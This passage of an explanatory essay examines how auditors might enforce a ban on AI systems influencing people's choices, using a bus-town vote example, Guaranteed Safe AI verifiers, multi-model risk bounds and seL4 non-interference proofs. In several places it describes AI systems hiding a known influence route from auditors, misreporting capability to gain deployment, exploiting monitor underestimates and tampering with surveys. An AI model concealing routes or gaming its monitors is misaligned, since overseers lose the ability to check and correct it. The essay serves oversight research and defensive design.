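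Critch's definition avoids the objection in principle because it refers to complete states of the world. Nobody can observe those, so auditors have to use coarser variables, which can make ordinary perception look like infiltration. Suppose a woman's phone shows her one of two equally likely posts, and she adopts the opinion in the one she sees. If P records exactly what her eyes received, infiltration is zero. If P records only whether she looked at her phone, the post predicts her next opinion but P does not, so the auditors measure 1 bit of infiltration.

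It is also unclear how to divide the boundary. In a comment on Critch's essay, Scott Garrabrant doubts that the boundary splits neatly into active and passive parts, since some features may seem to be under the control of both sides or neither. Critch answers that, given a list of fine-grained features, one could use the Shapley value, a standard method of dividing credit among contributors, to decide which side controls each feature more. Somebody would still have to supply that list.

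Another objection, from Abram Demski, is that living things move. When a grasshopper jumps, different regions of space make up its surface, so a blanket made of fixed variables would have to change at every jump or become enormous. A reply in the comments on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* was that this objection applies only to blankets that are fixed parts of a diagram. The general definition requires only statistical independence, which a moving boundary could satisfy. Demski has since withdrawn the criticism, and the title of his essay now makes an exception for "non-causal" blankets. The concept may survive with that exception, but a causal ban would still need a way to connect such a blanket to the effects of an agent's actions.

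### Influence through the senses

Even a perfect measure of infiltration would miss most of the influence that a ban on changing people's choices is meant to prevent. The new bus timetable changes whom residents meet and therefore what they hear, but this influence still reaches their minds through their eyes and ears, so it does not increase infiltration. The same is true of a pension default and of a Facebook message that reaches a voter through her friends.

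A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* similarly argues that it does not help a person much to know that an attacker can hijack her only through the channels she knows about. Cells have the same problem, because many viruses get into a cell when the cell lets them in, as it does with nutrients. To classify the virus's entry as a violation but not the nutrient's, an observer has to know something about what is good for the cell, which a definition based purely on information leaves out.

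A possible repair is to define a normal operating range for perception. Ordinary speech would fall inside the range. A noise loud enough to cause injury would fall outside it, as would an image or message so compelling that people stopped weighing it against anything else. To make this precise, auditors could use a model of how people normally perceive and decide, and count an action as a violation if it makes the model much less accurate at predicting a person. Walling a person in with concrete would also be a violation, because the model predicts that she can walk to the next street.

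Advertising is a hard case for this repair. People already live with a great deal of manipulative advertising, so much of it would count as acceptable under a model based on their normal responses, even if it does harm. The repair also depends on a reference model, because somebody has to decide which responses are normal.

The repair would not catch the bus timetable either. Residents who never meet the opponents still decide in the usual way from what they have heard, so the model predicts their decisions as accurately as before.

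Designers could go further and forbid highly capable AI systems from communicating with people at all. A separate system would block any action that carried a meaningful message. This would stop slogans, personalised arguments and irresistible images, but it would also prevent most of the uses people want such systems for. Like the bus town's rule against messages to voters, it would probably still allow the new timetable.

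## Judging the agent in a causal model that people keep

Most of the definitions so far left something for people to choose, such as the variables, the alternatives open to the agent or a normal range of perception. One proposal is to give people the whole job. They keep a causal model of their own and judge the agent in it, whatever the agent believes. For the bus town, this takes three steps:

1. The council commissions a reference model that covers the buses, the market and the vote. Experts who do not work for the operator check it.
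2. The council states the ban in the model's variables, for instance that no timetable may change the expected yes-share by more than 0.02 compared with the old one.
3. Before the digital mind changes the timetable, a program calculates the effect in the reference model and blocks the change if the effect is over the limit.

If the reference model is the full model, the program finds an effect of 0.10 and blocks the new timetable. It gives the same answer whether or not the digital mind knows about the market, so the digital mind no longer gains from its own ignorance. But it can still gain from the council's ignorance. If the reference model lacks the market, the program clears the new timetable, and a digital mind that knows about the market has a reason to keep quiet about it.

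### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a general version of this proposal. It defines a system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which may be a probability. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to check the outputs against the specification.

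Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 has a trained simulator that nobody can read. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. Nobody can derive people's preferences from physics, so level 3 seems to be the highest level achievable for a ban on influence. The paper also discusses conservative specifications, which require that a system have no incentive to influence certain variables. In a reference model, auditors could check this with the graphical test for instrumental control incentives.

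The world model does not have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, explains that a model can leave a quantity open as long as the true value lies within the range it allows. Suppose the auditors do not know how much a meeting with the opponents lowers a resident's chance of voting yes, but are sure that the figure is between 0 and 0.40. The new timetable prevents 0.4 meetings per resident, so it raises the yes-share by between

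0.4 × 0 = 0 and 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16

The true effect, 0.10, is inside this range. A verifier that requires the whole range to stay below 0.02 blocks the timetable even if nobody knows the exact figure. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest leaving part of what people do undetermined, in response to the worry that no model of human behaviour could be both readable and accurate.

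This handles uncertainty about the strength of an arrow, but it doesn't help when the model leaves out the market, because then there is no estimate to widen. The auditors could allow for unlisted routes by assuming that any timetable may also move the yes-share by up to some amount s. The verifier would then block every change if s is above 0.02, and someone would have to justify any value below that.

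### Whether people can write a good enough model of people

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the framework only moves the problem, since its users now have to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they asked directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules, and that it would be hard to get good enough data on starting conditions to prove much about the real world. For opinions and conversations, the rules are even less complete and the data is even harder to get.

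The defence's reply uses an example from biology. Someone could guarantee that a virus will not infect people by checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole human body. The check errs on the safe side, so it would also rule out some useful gene therapies. However, nobody has a comparable list of the ways to influence people's opinions. A commenter on the essay asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting it.

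The essay acknowledges much of this. Its approach is less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless the differences between people average out, and it seems unpromising for chatbots. Electrical grids and supply chains are better candidates.

The bus town is somewhere in between. If 10,000 residents each vote yes independently with probability 0.45, the yes-share will be within 1 percentage point of 45 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, although nobody can predict a single vote. A limit on the yes-share may therefore work better with a reference model than a rule about one resident's opinions would. But residents talk to each other, so their votes are not independent. In both Facebook experiments, during the 2010 and 2012 elections, most of the estimated extra votes came through friends.

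Accurate predictions do not show that a model is good enough. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors at any stage, from observation to feedback, can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through updates. The no-market model, an extreme case, predicts the yes-share correctly for as long as the old timetable runs.

Defenders of guaranteed safety therefore add a monitor, which compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup system if they diverge. They also suggest giving guarantees for short periods only. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next two steps. These measures make sense for an electrical grid, where a backup controller can restore the voltage. They do little against slow influence, because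 each short period can meet its guarantee while the effects add up, and a backup system can't restore conversations that residents have already missed.

Another suggestion in the essay is to limit the agent's choice by requiring a proof that only one solution satisfies the specification. If 1,024 timetables satisfy it, the agent has 10 bits of choice and could pick the timetable that helps it most in the vote. With a unique solution, the agent can only hand it over or decline, which is at most 1 bit. In the bus town, 1 bit is still enough to decide the vote if the new timetable is the only solution, because handing it over wins the vote and declining loses it.

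The essay predicts that narrow AI assistants will help write the model by suggesting parts of it and looking for counterexamples, while human experts keep it readable. It advises against full automation because a mistaken or misaligned assistant could then put its errors into the standard used to judge the agent. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes instead that agents learn world models that are open to formal analysis from the start, building a symbolic version as they learn. That would make audits much easier, but a ban stated in such a model would again depend on what the agent had learned.

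### Two models side by side

Auditors with a reference model still have a use for the agent's model, because the agent may know a route that they missed. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, provide a notation that holds both. A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is a causal diagram with decisions and utilities for several agents. Normally, all the agents know the one true diagram. In the extended version, a model S has two parts:

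S = (Mˢ, (Pᵢˢ) for each agent i)

Mˢ is a diagram of the situation. Pᵢˢ gives the probability that agent i assigns to each model in a shared list. Each model also describes the agents' beliefs, so the notation covers what each agent thinks the others believe. S\* is the objective model on the list.

In the paper's example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capability honestly. The capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI system gets 1 point if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see the capability and deploys only an honest system. The AI system wrongly believes that the human cannot see it and is looking for a weak system. It therefore always reports low capability and expects to score 1. Its real average is

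0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

When the capability is high, reporting low capability leads to deployment in the AI system's diagram but prevents it in the human's. An auditor needs the system's diagram to know how the system was trying to influence the human's decision, and the human's diagram to know what effect it had.

Most earlier work on such games assumes that the players started with the same probabilities and then saw different evidence. Foxabbott and colleagues drop this assumption. Their example violates it, since each side is certain of a different model. They mention in a footnote that the "ground truth" diagram can represent the beliefs of whoever draws it. For a ban on influence, S\* would be the reference model, and it could be wrong even if it is called objective.

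Beliefs about beliefs matter if the agent knows how the auditors judge it. If the digital mind has the full model and knows that the auditors have the no-market model, it can predict which timetables they will clear. Foxabbott and colleagues solve such problems from the bottom up. They find the best choice for an agent that treats everybody else's behaviour as fixed, insert that choice into the level above, and repeat. Auditors could use the same method to work out which timetables an operator would submit if it knew more than they did.

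### Four pairs of verdicts

Two models give two verdicts on each action:

| Agent's model | Reference model | What the auditors should do |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Permits | Allow the action, and go on looking for routes that both models lack |
| Forbids | Forbids | Block the action |
| Permits | Forbids | Block the action, tell the agent why, and check that the reference model is not too strict |
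| Forbids | Permits | Hold the action until they understand the route, then correct whichever model is wrong |

If both models come from the same data, their agreement that an action is harmless is weak evidence. Anyone who has only seen votes under the old timetable could miss the effect of the market.

If only the reference model forbids the action, the agent may not know about the route by which the action would influence people. The auditors should still block the action, but they have no evidence that the agent meant to influence anyone. If only the agent's model forbids it, the auditors may learn about a route that the reference model lacks. For example, the agent might know that people argue about politics at the market, which the council didn't think to include. The agent might also be wrong, in which case the town has waited unnecessarily.

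This last case creates a bad incentive, because a digital mind keeps the new timetable only if it doesn't report the market. If developers train on such outcomes, they will favour systems that stay silent or don't know. The auditors could offset this by rewarding the agent for each disclosed route that they confirm, though the agent might then invent routes.

### Finding the vote in the agent's model

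To get a verdict from the agent's model, the auditors first have to find what represents the vote in it. Suppose the digital mind's model has no variable for the vote but has a variable R, which is 1 if its contract continues next year and 0 if not. The contract normally continues exactly when a majority votes yes, so an auditor proposes reading R = 1 as "the mandate passes".

Causal abstraction offers a test for such translations. One model is an abstraction of another if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

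τ(result of i in the agent's model) = result of ω(i) in the reference model

Here i is an intervention, τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. The auditor's proposal meets the test for timetables. The new timetable leads to a pass in both models, with R = 1 in the agent's model, which translates as a pass, and a yes-share of 0.55 in the reference model. The old timetable leads to a defeat in both models.

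Suppose the council extends the contract by decree while the old timetable runs. In the agent's model, R = 1, which translates as "the mandate passes". But in the reference model, the yes-share is still 0.45 and the mandate fails. The translation is wrong because it treats R, a consequence of the vote, as the vote's result. Without the decree, the auditor would have had no sign of the mistake.

The same difficulty appears in training. Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem ARC described in 2021, is the task of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including things its trainers can't check. The trainers can ask it "Will this timetable change the vote?", but they can reward correct answers only where they know the answer themselves. A system that honestly translates its own model and one that predicts what a human checker would say will both do well on those questions. They give different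 answers about routes that no checker knows, which are the ones the auditors most need to hear about.

Ontology identification is the wider problem of finding what a goal or rule refers to in a model that uses different concepts. In a standard example, designers tell an AI system to make diamonds and define diamond in terms of carbon atoms. The system later adopts a better theory of physics that has no basic variable for atoms, and must work out what now counts as a diamond. "Preference" is even harder to identify, because people haven't settled what it means in their own models. In the bus town, the verdict on the same timetable depended on whether stated, revealed or reflective preferences were used.

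A translation can also be meaningless even if it passes every test. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match almost any neural network to almost any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task that the models could not do.

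This is possible because the translation can itself compute what the algorithm computes. Suppose a network with random weights responds to eight timetables with eight different patterns of activity. An auditor can label each pattern "wins the vote" or "loses the vote". There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to do this, and one of them labels all eight timetables correctly. The information about which timetables win is then in the auditor's table, and the network only provides a different pattern for each timetable.

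Researchers therefore limit the translations they allow. Most use linear ones, which compute a concept as a weighted sum of the network's activity. They can also fit a translation on some cases and test it on others. But an agent might represent the vote in a way that no linear translation can capture, and auditors would then wrongly conclude that its model doesn't contain the vote. If they allow more complicated translations, they risk finding the vote in a system that doesn't represent it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the two errors.

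Levine describes a more hopeful approach by John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study "natural latents", hidden variables that meet certain conditions. If two models make the same predictions, the natural latents in one must translate into those in the other. The result is robust to approximation. However, auditors most need a translation when the agent's model predicts something about people that the auditors' model does not, and in those cases the requirement of matching predictions is not met.

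### Recovering the agent's model from its behaviour

Auditors can instead try to infer the agent's model from its choices. In the earlier example of a bet, an agent could take a guaranteed 0.5 points or bet on an event that an experimenter made possible with probability q. If the agent starts betting at q ≈ 0.83, an observer can work out that the agent gives the event a probability of 0.5 / 0.83 ≈ 0.6 once the event is possible. The proof that robust agents have causal models repeats this inference for one probability after another, as Levine explains.

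The calculation assumes that the observer knows the prize is worth 1 point to the agent. An agent that valued the prize at 0.75 points and gave the event a probability of 0.8 would switch at the same q, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Levine notes that behaviour cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model without further assumptions. The method also needs unlimited exact answers about the agent's policy. One of the open problems in Levine's survey is how many experiments the method would take with an agent whose choices are partly random.

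In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study what observers who have watched an agent in one environment can infer about what it would do in another. They assume that the observers know the agent's utility and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the first environment.

In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, which I call A and B in the table below.

 

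Treatment A works for 40 per cent of patients in training and treatment B for 60 per cent. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the observers saw in training but disagree about the new patients:

| Model the system might have | A works | B works | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |
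| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |

The observers cannot tell which model the system has. They can infer only that its estimate of B's advantage over A lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so they can't rule out either choice. If the system learns only that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed, and not how, the range widens to between −1 and 1, and the training data do nothing to narrow it.

Bellot and colleagues also asked what a system's behaviour reveals about its view of its own decisions. They call a decision fair if a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Observers can never conclude that a system believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, because a belief in perfect fairness fits any behaviour. Observers can learn a little more about harm. Treatment B harms a patient if A would have worked and B does not. In the example, the system's estimate of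 how often this happens could be anything from 0 to 40 per cent.

The milder bans on influence also depend on the agent's causal model. For example, a recommender might be able to show either the apolitical post, which earns 5 clicks, or the dull political one, which earns 8. One system's model predicts that the dull post would earn only 4 clicks if the user's opinions stayed mild, while another's predicts that it would earn 8 whatever her opinions were. Both systems show the dull post every time, but only the first gains, according to its own model, by changing her opinions.

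Auditors could separate the two systems by fixing the user's opinions at mild and telling both systems. Only the first would then switch to the apolitical post. Ward and colleagues did something similar when they told GPT-4 that an ambulance was already on its way. Auditors can rarely fix real people's opinions, so they have to convince the system that those opinions are fixed.

Observations from several environments and knowledge of the causal structure both narrow the range of possible models. Weaker assumptions widen it. For example, if the medical system's predictions can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the lowest possible value for B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55. Bellot and colleagues take their results as support for designing world models deliberately, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

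Reading the causal model directly from the network would avoid these limits, but researchers can only partly do this. Levine wrote in September 2026 that engineers often cannot understand how an AI system thinks except by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. Investigators of the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, relied on such text in July 2026. Newer AI models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

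A chain of thought may reveal a route, for instance if the digital mind writes that fewer buses will keep people away from the opponents' stall. But the route may be in its model even if no such sentence appears. Replays of the Mythos 5 incident also showed that a system's reasoning during a task can conflict with its answers to direct questions.

### Requiring the ban to hold in every plausible model

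Auditors who don't fully trust any one reference model can keep several and block an action if any plausible model predicts too high a risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out when this gives a guarantee in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee whose members have different theories, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule that member, whereas the true risk cannot exceed the highest estimate from the whole committee, so the committee acts on that estimate.

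In practice, some theories are more plausible than others. Each theory has a prior weight, and its posterior weight is proportional to the prior times the probability it gave to the data. The method ranks the theories from the heaviest down and keeps the nth one if

wₙ ≥ α(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w is the posterior weight and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how cautious the method is. A smaller α keeps more theories. Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest risk in the set is then at least as high as the true risk.

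Suppose the bus town's auditors have three models, in which the market has no effect, a weak effect and a strong effect on the vote. The models have weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, respectively. The auditors block any change whose risk of deciding the vote is above 0.10. The table gives that risk for four possible changes.

| Change | No effect (0.70) | Weak effect (0.25) | Strong effect (0.05) | Average | Highest |
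|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer buses on market day | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.90 |
| Bus stop further from the market | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.30 |
| Later last bus | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| New paint on the buses | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.02 |

For the first change, the average is

0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.072

so it passes if the auditors use the average and fails if they use the highest risk. The average lets all four changes through. The cautious rule allows only the paint. If the market really has a weak effect or none, which the auditors think 95 per cent likely, the town has given up three acceptable changes.

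The result also depends on α. With α = 0.10, the strong-effect model drops out because its weight is only 0.05. The highest remaining risk for the first change is 0.08, so the change passes. But if the auditors want the guarantee to hold with probability 0.90 even when the strong-effect model is true, and that model's prior weight was also 0.05, α has to be below 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. A lower prior weight on the true model requires a smaller α, which means the auditors must keep more models.

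More data may not help, because all three models can predict the same votes under the old timetable, in which case their weights never change while it runs. A trial of the new timetable in a few districts could distinguish them. If the result was 14 times as likely under each of the other two models as under the strong-effect model, the strong-effect model's weight would fall to just under α = 0.004 and it would drop out. The operator would then have three more changes to choose from, so it has a reason to want the trial, and the auditors have a reason to run it themselves. The trial may also influence votes in those districts, which is what the ban was meant to prevent.

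Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with 10 arms. The machine exploded and ended the episode if a single reward went above a certain level, so the arms that paid best were also the most dangerous. With α close to 0, the method rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. With α in between, the method did about as well as using the average.

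Even a version that knew the true risks allowed many deaths when the limit was 0.10 per action. An agent that takes a risk of 0.10 at each of 25 steps dies with probability

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

A limit on each timetable would likewise need a second limit on the risk from all of them together.

The auditors may also learn about influence only from a record, such as a survey of residents about whether anything swayed their vote. One theory might then predict actual influence while another predicts the survey's results. As long as the survey is accurate, the data can't distinguish the two theories. If the digital mind could change how residents answer, an action might look harmless under the second theory but not the first. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set until the record first fails. A cautious rule can therefore block the first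 attempt to tamper with the survey, provided that tampering is a harm under the true theory.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. Such theories are easy to invent for influence, such as one in which a bus that leaves a minute late decides the vote. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent. They also warn that if a neural network estimates the risks, the agent may learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

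The guarantee holds only if the true theory has some prior weight. If every model on the auditors' list leaves out the market, the new timetable passes under every model, and using the highest risk estimate is no safer than using the average. Proofs in computer security have failed similarly when the model left out the hardware.

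## What computer security learned from proving non-interference

For more than forty years, computer security researchers have judged programs using models that people maintain. Computers often run untrusted programs alongside data that those programs must not leak. Researchers therefore define what it means for one part of a computer not to affect another, and try to prove that a model of the machine meets the definition. The untrusted program doesn't supply this model and can't change it.

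### The 1982 definition

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the best-known definition, non-interference. It divides users into "high" users, who may see secrets, and "low" users, who may not. What low users see must be the same whatever the high users do. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes it in terms of security domains, which are groups of users or programs. One domain does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence the outputs the other later sees.

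In symbols, let w be a sequence of commands from all users, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the high users' commands. A system satisfies non-interference if, for every w,

low outputs after w = low outputs after purge(w)

Suppose Hana is a high user and Leo a low one, and they share a disk with room for two files.

| Commands | Reply to Leo |
|---|---|
| Leo saves a file | "saved" |
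| Hana saves two files, then Leo saves one | "disk full" |

Deleting Hana's commands from the second row gives the first row, but Leo's reply is different, so Hana interferes with him. The designers can fix this by giving each user room for one file. Leo's first save then always succeeds and his second always fails. To prove that Hana doesn't interfere with Leo in command sequences of any length, the designers check individual commands: Hana's change only her half of the disk, and the replies to Leo depend only on his half.

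In a ban on influence, the AI agent takes Hana's place and the person it must not influence takes Leo's. Non-interference is then a strict ban whose baseline is an agent that does nothing. The definition refers only to commands and replies, not to what the program believes, so a program that fills a shared disk interferes even if it doesn't know that anyone shares it.

The result depends on somebody else's model of the system. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, lecture notes on the 1982 paper, distinguishes a security policy, which defines what a system must satisfy, from a model, which describes what the system does. The model of the shared disk has two possible replies to Leo. If his saves also take longer when Hana's half is full, he can learn something about her by timing them. The proof still holds because the model doesn't include the time a save takes as an output.

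Researchers have also disagreed about how to represent causes in such models. A rival definition, nondeducibility, concerns what low users can work out about high ones. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean argued that this is a theory of shared information. Two people who read the same weather report share information even if neither has influenced the other. McLean found treating causal factors properly "very tricky" and concluded that the models had to include programs among a system's inputs.

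### Channels that nobody intended

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) had already described how hard it is to list a system's outputs. A customer gives confidential data to a service program that somebody else wrote, and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Even if messages and shared files are blocked, the owner still receives a bill, and the amount could encode a few bits of the data. The program also affects how busy the computer is, which other programs can observe. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all".

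The safest rule would forbid the program from calling any other program, but Lampson considered this impractical. He proposed instead that the customer decide in advance what goes into every such channel. The customer would fix the bill, as with a purchase order, and choose a pattern of machine use. The operating system would then make the program match that pattern, slowing it down if necessary. If that was too burdensome, the customer could allow a limited amount of information to leak.

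All these remedies require a list of the channels. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He gave examples to illustrate the full range he could think of, and treated them as sufficient for the sake of argument. The bus town's auditors face the same problem when they list the ways a timetable might affect a vote.

### The refinement problem

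A model can also contain the right outputs and still hide a leak, because it describes them too loosely. Engineers usually prove security for a simplified description of a program, called a specification, and then prove that the real code refines it:

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows

For many properties this is enough. If no allowed behaviour includes a crash, the code never crashes. But non-interference compares behaviours with one another, and a comparison that holds for the specification can fail for the code.

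Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, give the example of a random-number generator whose specification says only that it returns an integer. Code that returns a secret number satisfies this specification. A version with a single secret bit shows what goes wrong:

| Secret | Outputs the specification allows | Output of the code |
|---|---|---|
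| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The code reveals the secret every time, even though it produces only outputs that the specification allows. The specification seems to leak nothing because it allows the same outputs for either secret.

The bus town's auditors could make the same mistake with a model that predicts only that the yes-share will be between 0.40 and 0.60 under either timetable. The two ranges are identical, so the timetable seems to have no effect, but the true yes-shares are 0.45 and 0.55, which both fall within the range. Auditors who are unsure of the numbers should therefore calculate a range for the effect itself, like the earlier range of 0 to 0.16, instead of comparing the ranges for the two outcomes.

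### The seL4 proof

In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a version of non-interference for the code of a working operating-system kernel, the central program that controls memory and decides which other programs run. The seL4 kernel can divide a computer into partitions and let information pass between them only in permitted directions.

The property they proved, nonleakage, compares two possible states of the computer, s and t. Suppose s and t agree on the state of the scheduler, which decides whose turn it is, and on the contents of partition p and every partition allowed to send it information, directly or through others. Then, for any number of steps n,

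contents of p, n steps after s = contents of p, n steps after t

A difference anywhere else in the computer therefore never reaches p. Nonleakage hides what other partitions contain but not when they run. Every partition already has this timing information, because seL4 runs the partitions on a fixed schedule.

The proof covers 8,830 lines of C code and takes up 27,756 lines in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. To avoid the refinement problem, Murray and colleagues removed every open choice whose result a user could see. The proof took about 51 person-months, of which about 23 went into making the specification more exact. The earlier proof that the C code refines the specification took much more work, around 25 person-years.

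The work also uncovered channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last token granting access to it is deleted, so the effect of deleting a token depends on whether another partition still holds one for the same object. Murray and colleagues added the assumption that a spare copy of every token exists where no partition can reach it, and proved that this closes the channel. They also assumed that the computer's setup disables all interrupts (signals from devices) except the timer's.

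Murray and colleagues also assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code were correct. They point out that if somebody moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers, which are small stores of data, and forgot to clear them between partitions, one partition could leave data there for the next. The proof might still hold, because the kernel never reads these registers. The proof's model would then omit the registers, much as the no-market model omits the market.

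The model also left out exact timing. Murray and colleagues said so and listed timing channels that certainly existed in seL4. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the verification of seL4 did not represent time, so it could not support any claim about timing channels.

### Hidden state in processors

Programmers rely on a model of the processor called the instruction set architecture. It specifies what each instruction does to registers and memory, but not how long it takes. Processors also have hidden state, such as caches (small, fast copies of recently used memory), that affects how fast programs run but not what they compute. To prevent timing from revealing secrets, cryptographers had long written "constant-time" code, which keeps secrets from influencing the few things they believed could affect timing.

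In 2018, researchers disclosed the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which showed that secrets could affect hidden state in ways that the constant-time rules did not cover. Code could follow every rule and still leak secrets on a real processor because the programmers' model left out part of the machine, even if their reasoning within that model was flawless.

Later researchers responded by adding time and hidden state to their models. One approach, time protection, prevents programs in different domains from affecting each other through shared hardware. The operating system either divides a piece of hardware between the domains or resets it before the next domain's turn. A reset may take between, say, 20 and 50 microseconds, depending on what the last program did, so the system always waits the full 50. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*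 (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) gave the first precise definition of time protection and proved it for a general model of an operating system.

Buckley and colleagues then connected time protection to seL4's specification. Manufacturers deliberately leave many details of hidden state unspecified, so nobody can predict the exact order in which a processor uses memory. The proof therefore covers every possible order within the set of memory addresses a program might touch. To avoid the refinement problem, it assumes that the order depends only on hardware state that the running program is allowed to observe. The proof shows that if the kernel and hardware meet a list of requirements, no secrets pass through the modelled hidden state.

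Ordinary processors do not meet such requirements. Trustworthy Systems is the group behind much of this work, and its project page, *Time Protection*, says that complete time protection is not possible on current hardware. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the Intel-type and Arm processors the group tested had no way to reset some of their hidden state. The group and its partners in Zürich now have a research processor with the missing features.

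The proof for seL4 itself was still unfinished in September 2026. Sison (2026) reports in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that an earlier attempt to add a record of touched addresses to the specification broke more than 685 existing proofs. Many of them relied on nothing changing when the kernel only reads memory. The group is now trying to prove that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. The waiting times also need a reliable upper limit, and Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) were still using placeholder figures for how long instructions take.

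Researchers have made more progress with small processors. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, start from a leakage contract, which lists the events that may affect timing, such as which memory addresses a program uses. For any program and public data, they prove in effect that

if the listed events are the same for every secret, then the timing is the same for every secret

Here "timing" means everything an observer sees at each tick of the processor's clock. The contract allows a processor to delay its response to an interrupt, for example, but a secret must not affect the delay. Lau and colleagues combined their proof with an automatic check of an encryption program. The final theorem covers the program and the processor together and no longer depends on the contract being right.

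The theorem does not cover power consumption, timing differences within one clock tick, or attacks that need physical access to the machine. *SCHERI* (2026) proves a related property for another processor design, assuming that programs do not modify their own code. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) concludes that the usual constant-time definition is not enough for programs that respond to users as they run, and develops broader definitions.

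### From processors to people

The most useful technique to borrow is the fixed interface. The seL4 scheduler follows an order set in advance, so no partition can affect which one runs next, although a partition can still overrun its turn slightly. The bus town could similarly fix the number of market-day buses in a public schedule that the digital mind can't change. Nobody would need to estimate how many votes a bus affects, and the rule would block every way of influencing votes that begins with those buses, including ways nobody has thought of. This would make the town's bus service less flexible, just as time protection makes computers slower.

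Security researchers also write down their assumptions. Murray and colleagues argue that anyone evaluating a system built on seL4 can then focus on checking those assumptions, which is much easier than proving security again. If the town's auditors wrote "the timetable does not affect whom residents meet", someone who knew the market could object. The auditors could then add the market to their model and check the timetable again, much as researchers added time to theirs. However, revising the model does not undo a leak or an election that has already happened.

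Other parts of the method depend on people having built the thing they protect. A processor has a specified interface, and engineers can change the processor if it doesn't fit the model, as they did when they added an instruction that resets hidden state. Nobody has a specification of how a resident forms opinions or can reset her between conversations. Engineers can also run a test machine twice from the same starting state with different secrets, but a resident lives through only one campaign.

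The aim is different too, because some influence on people is welcome. Even in computing, strict non-interference is often too strong. A login screen has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords, so its response depends on a secret. Encryption is a similar example in Purdue University's notes, because the public message depends on a secret without revealing it.

Sison and colleagues allow welcome flows by listing permitted channels and forbidding all others. In their example, a web browser that handles passwords may reach the internet only through a trusted filter. This works when the permitted and forbidden flows use different channels. In the bus town, the same timetable helps residents reach hospital and keeps them away from the market, so the council can't permit one effect and forbid the other by listing channels.

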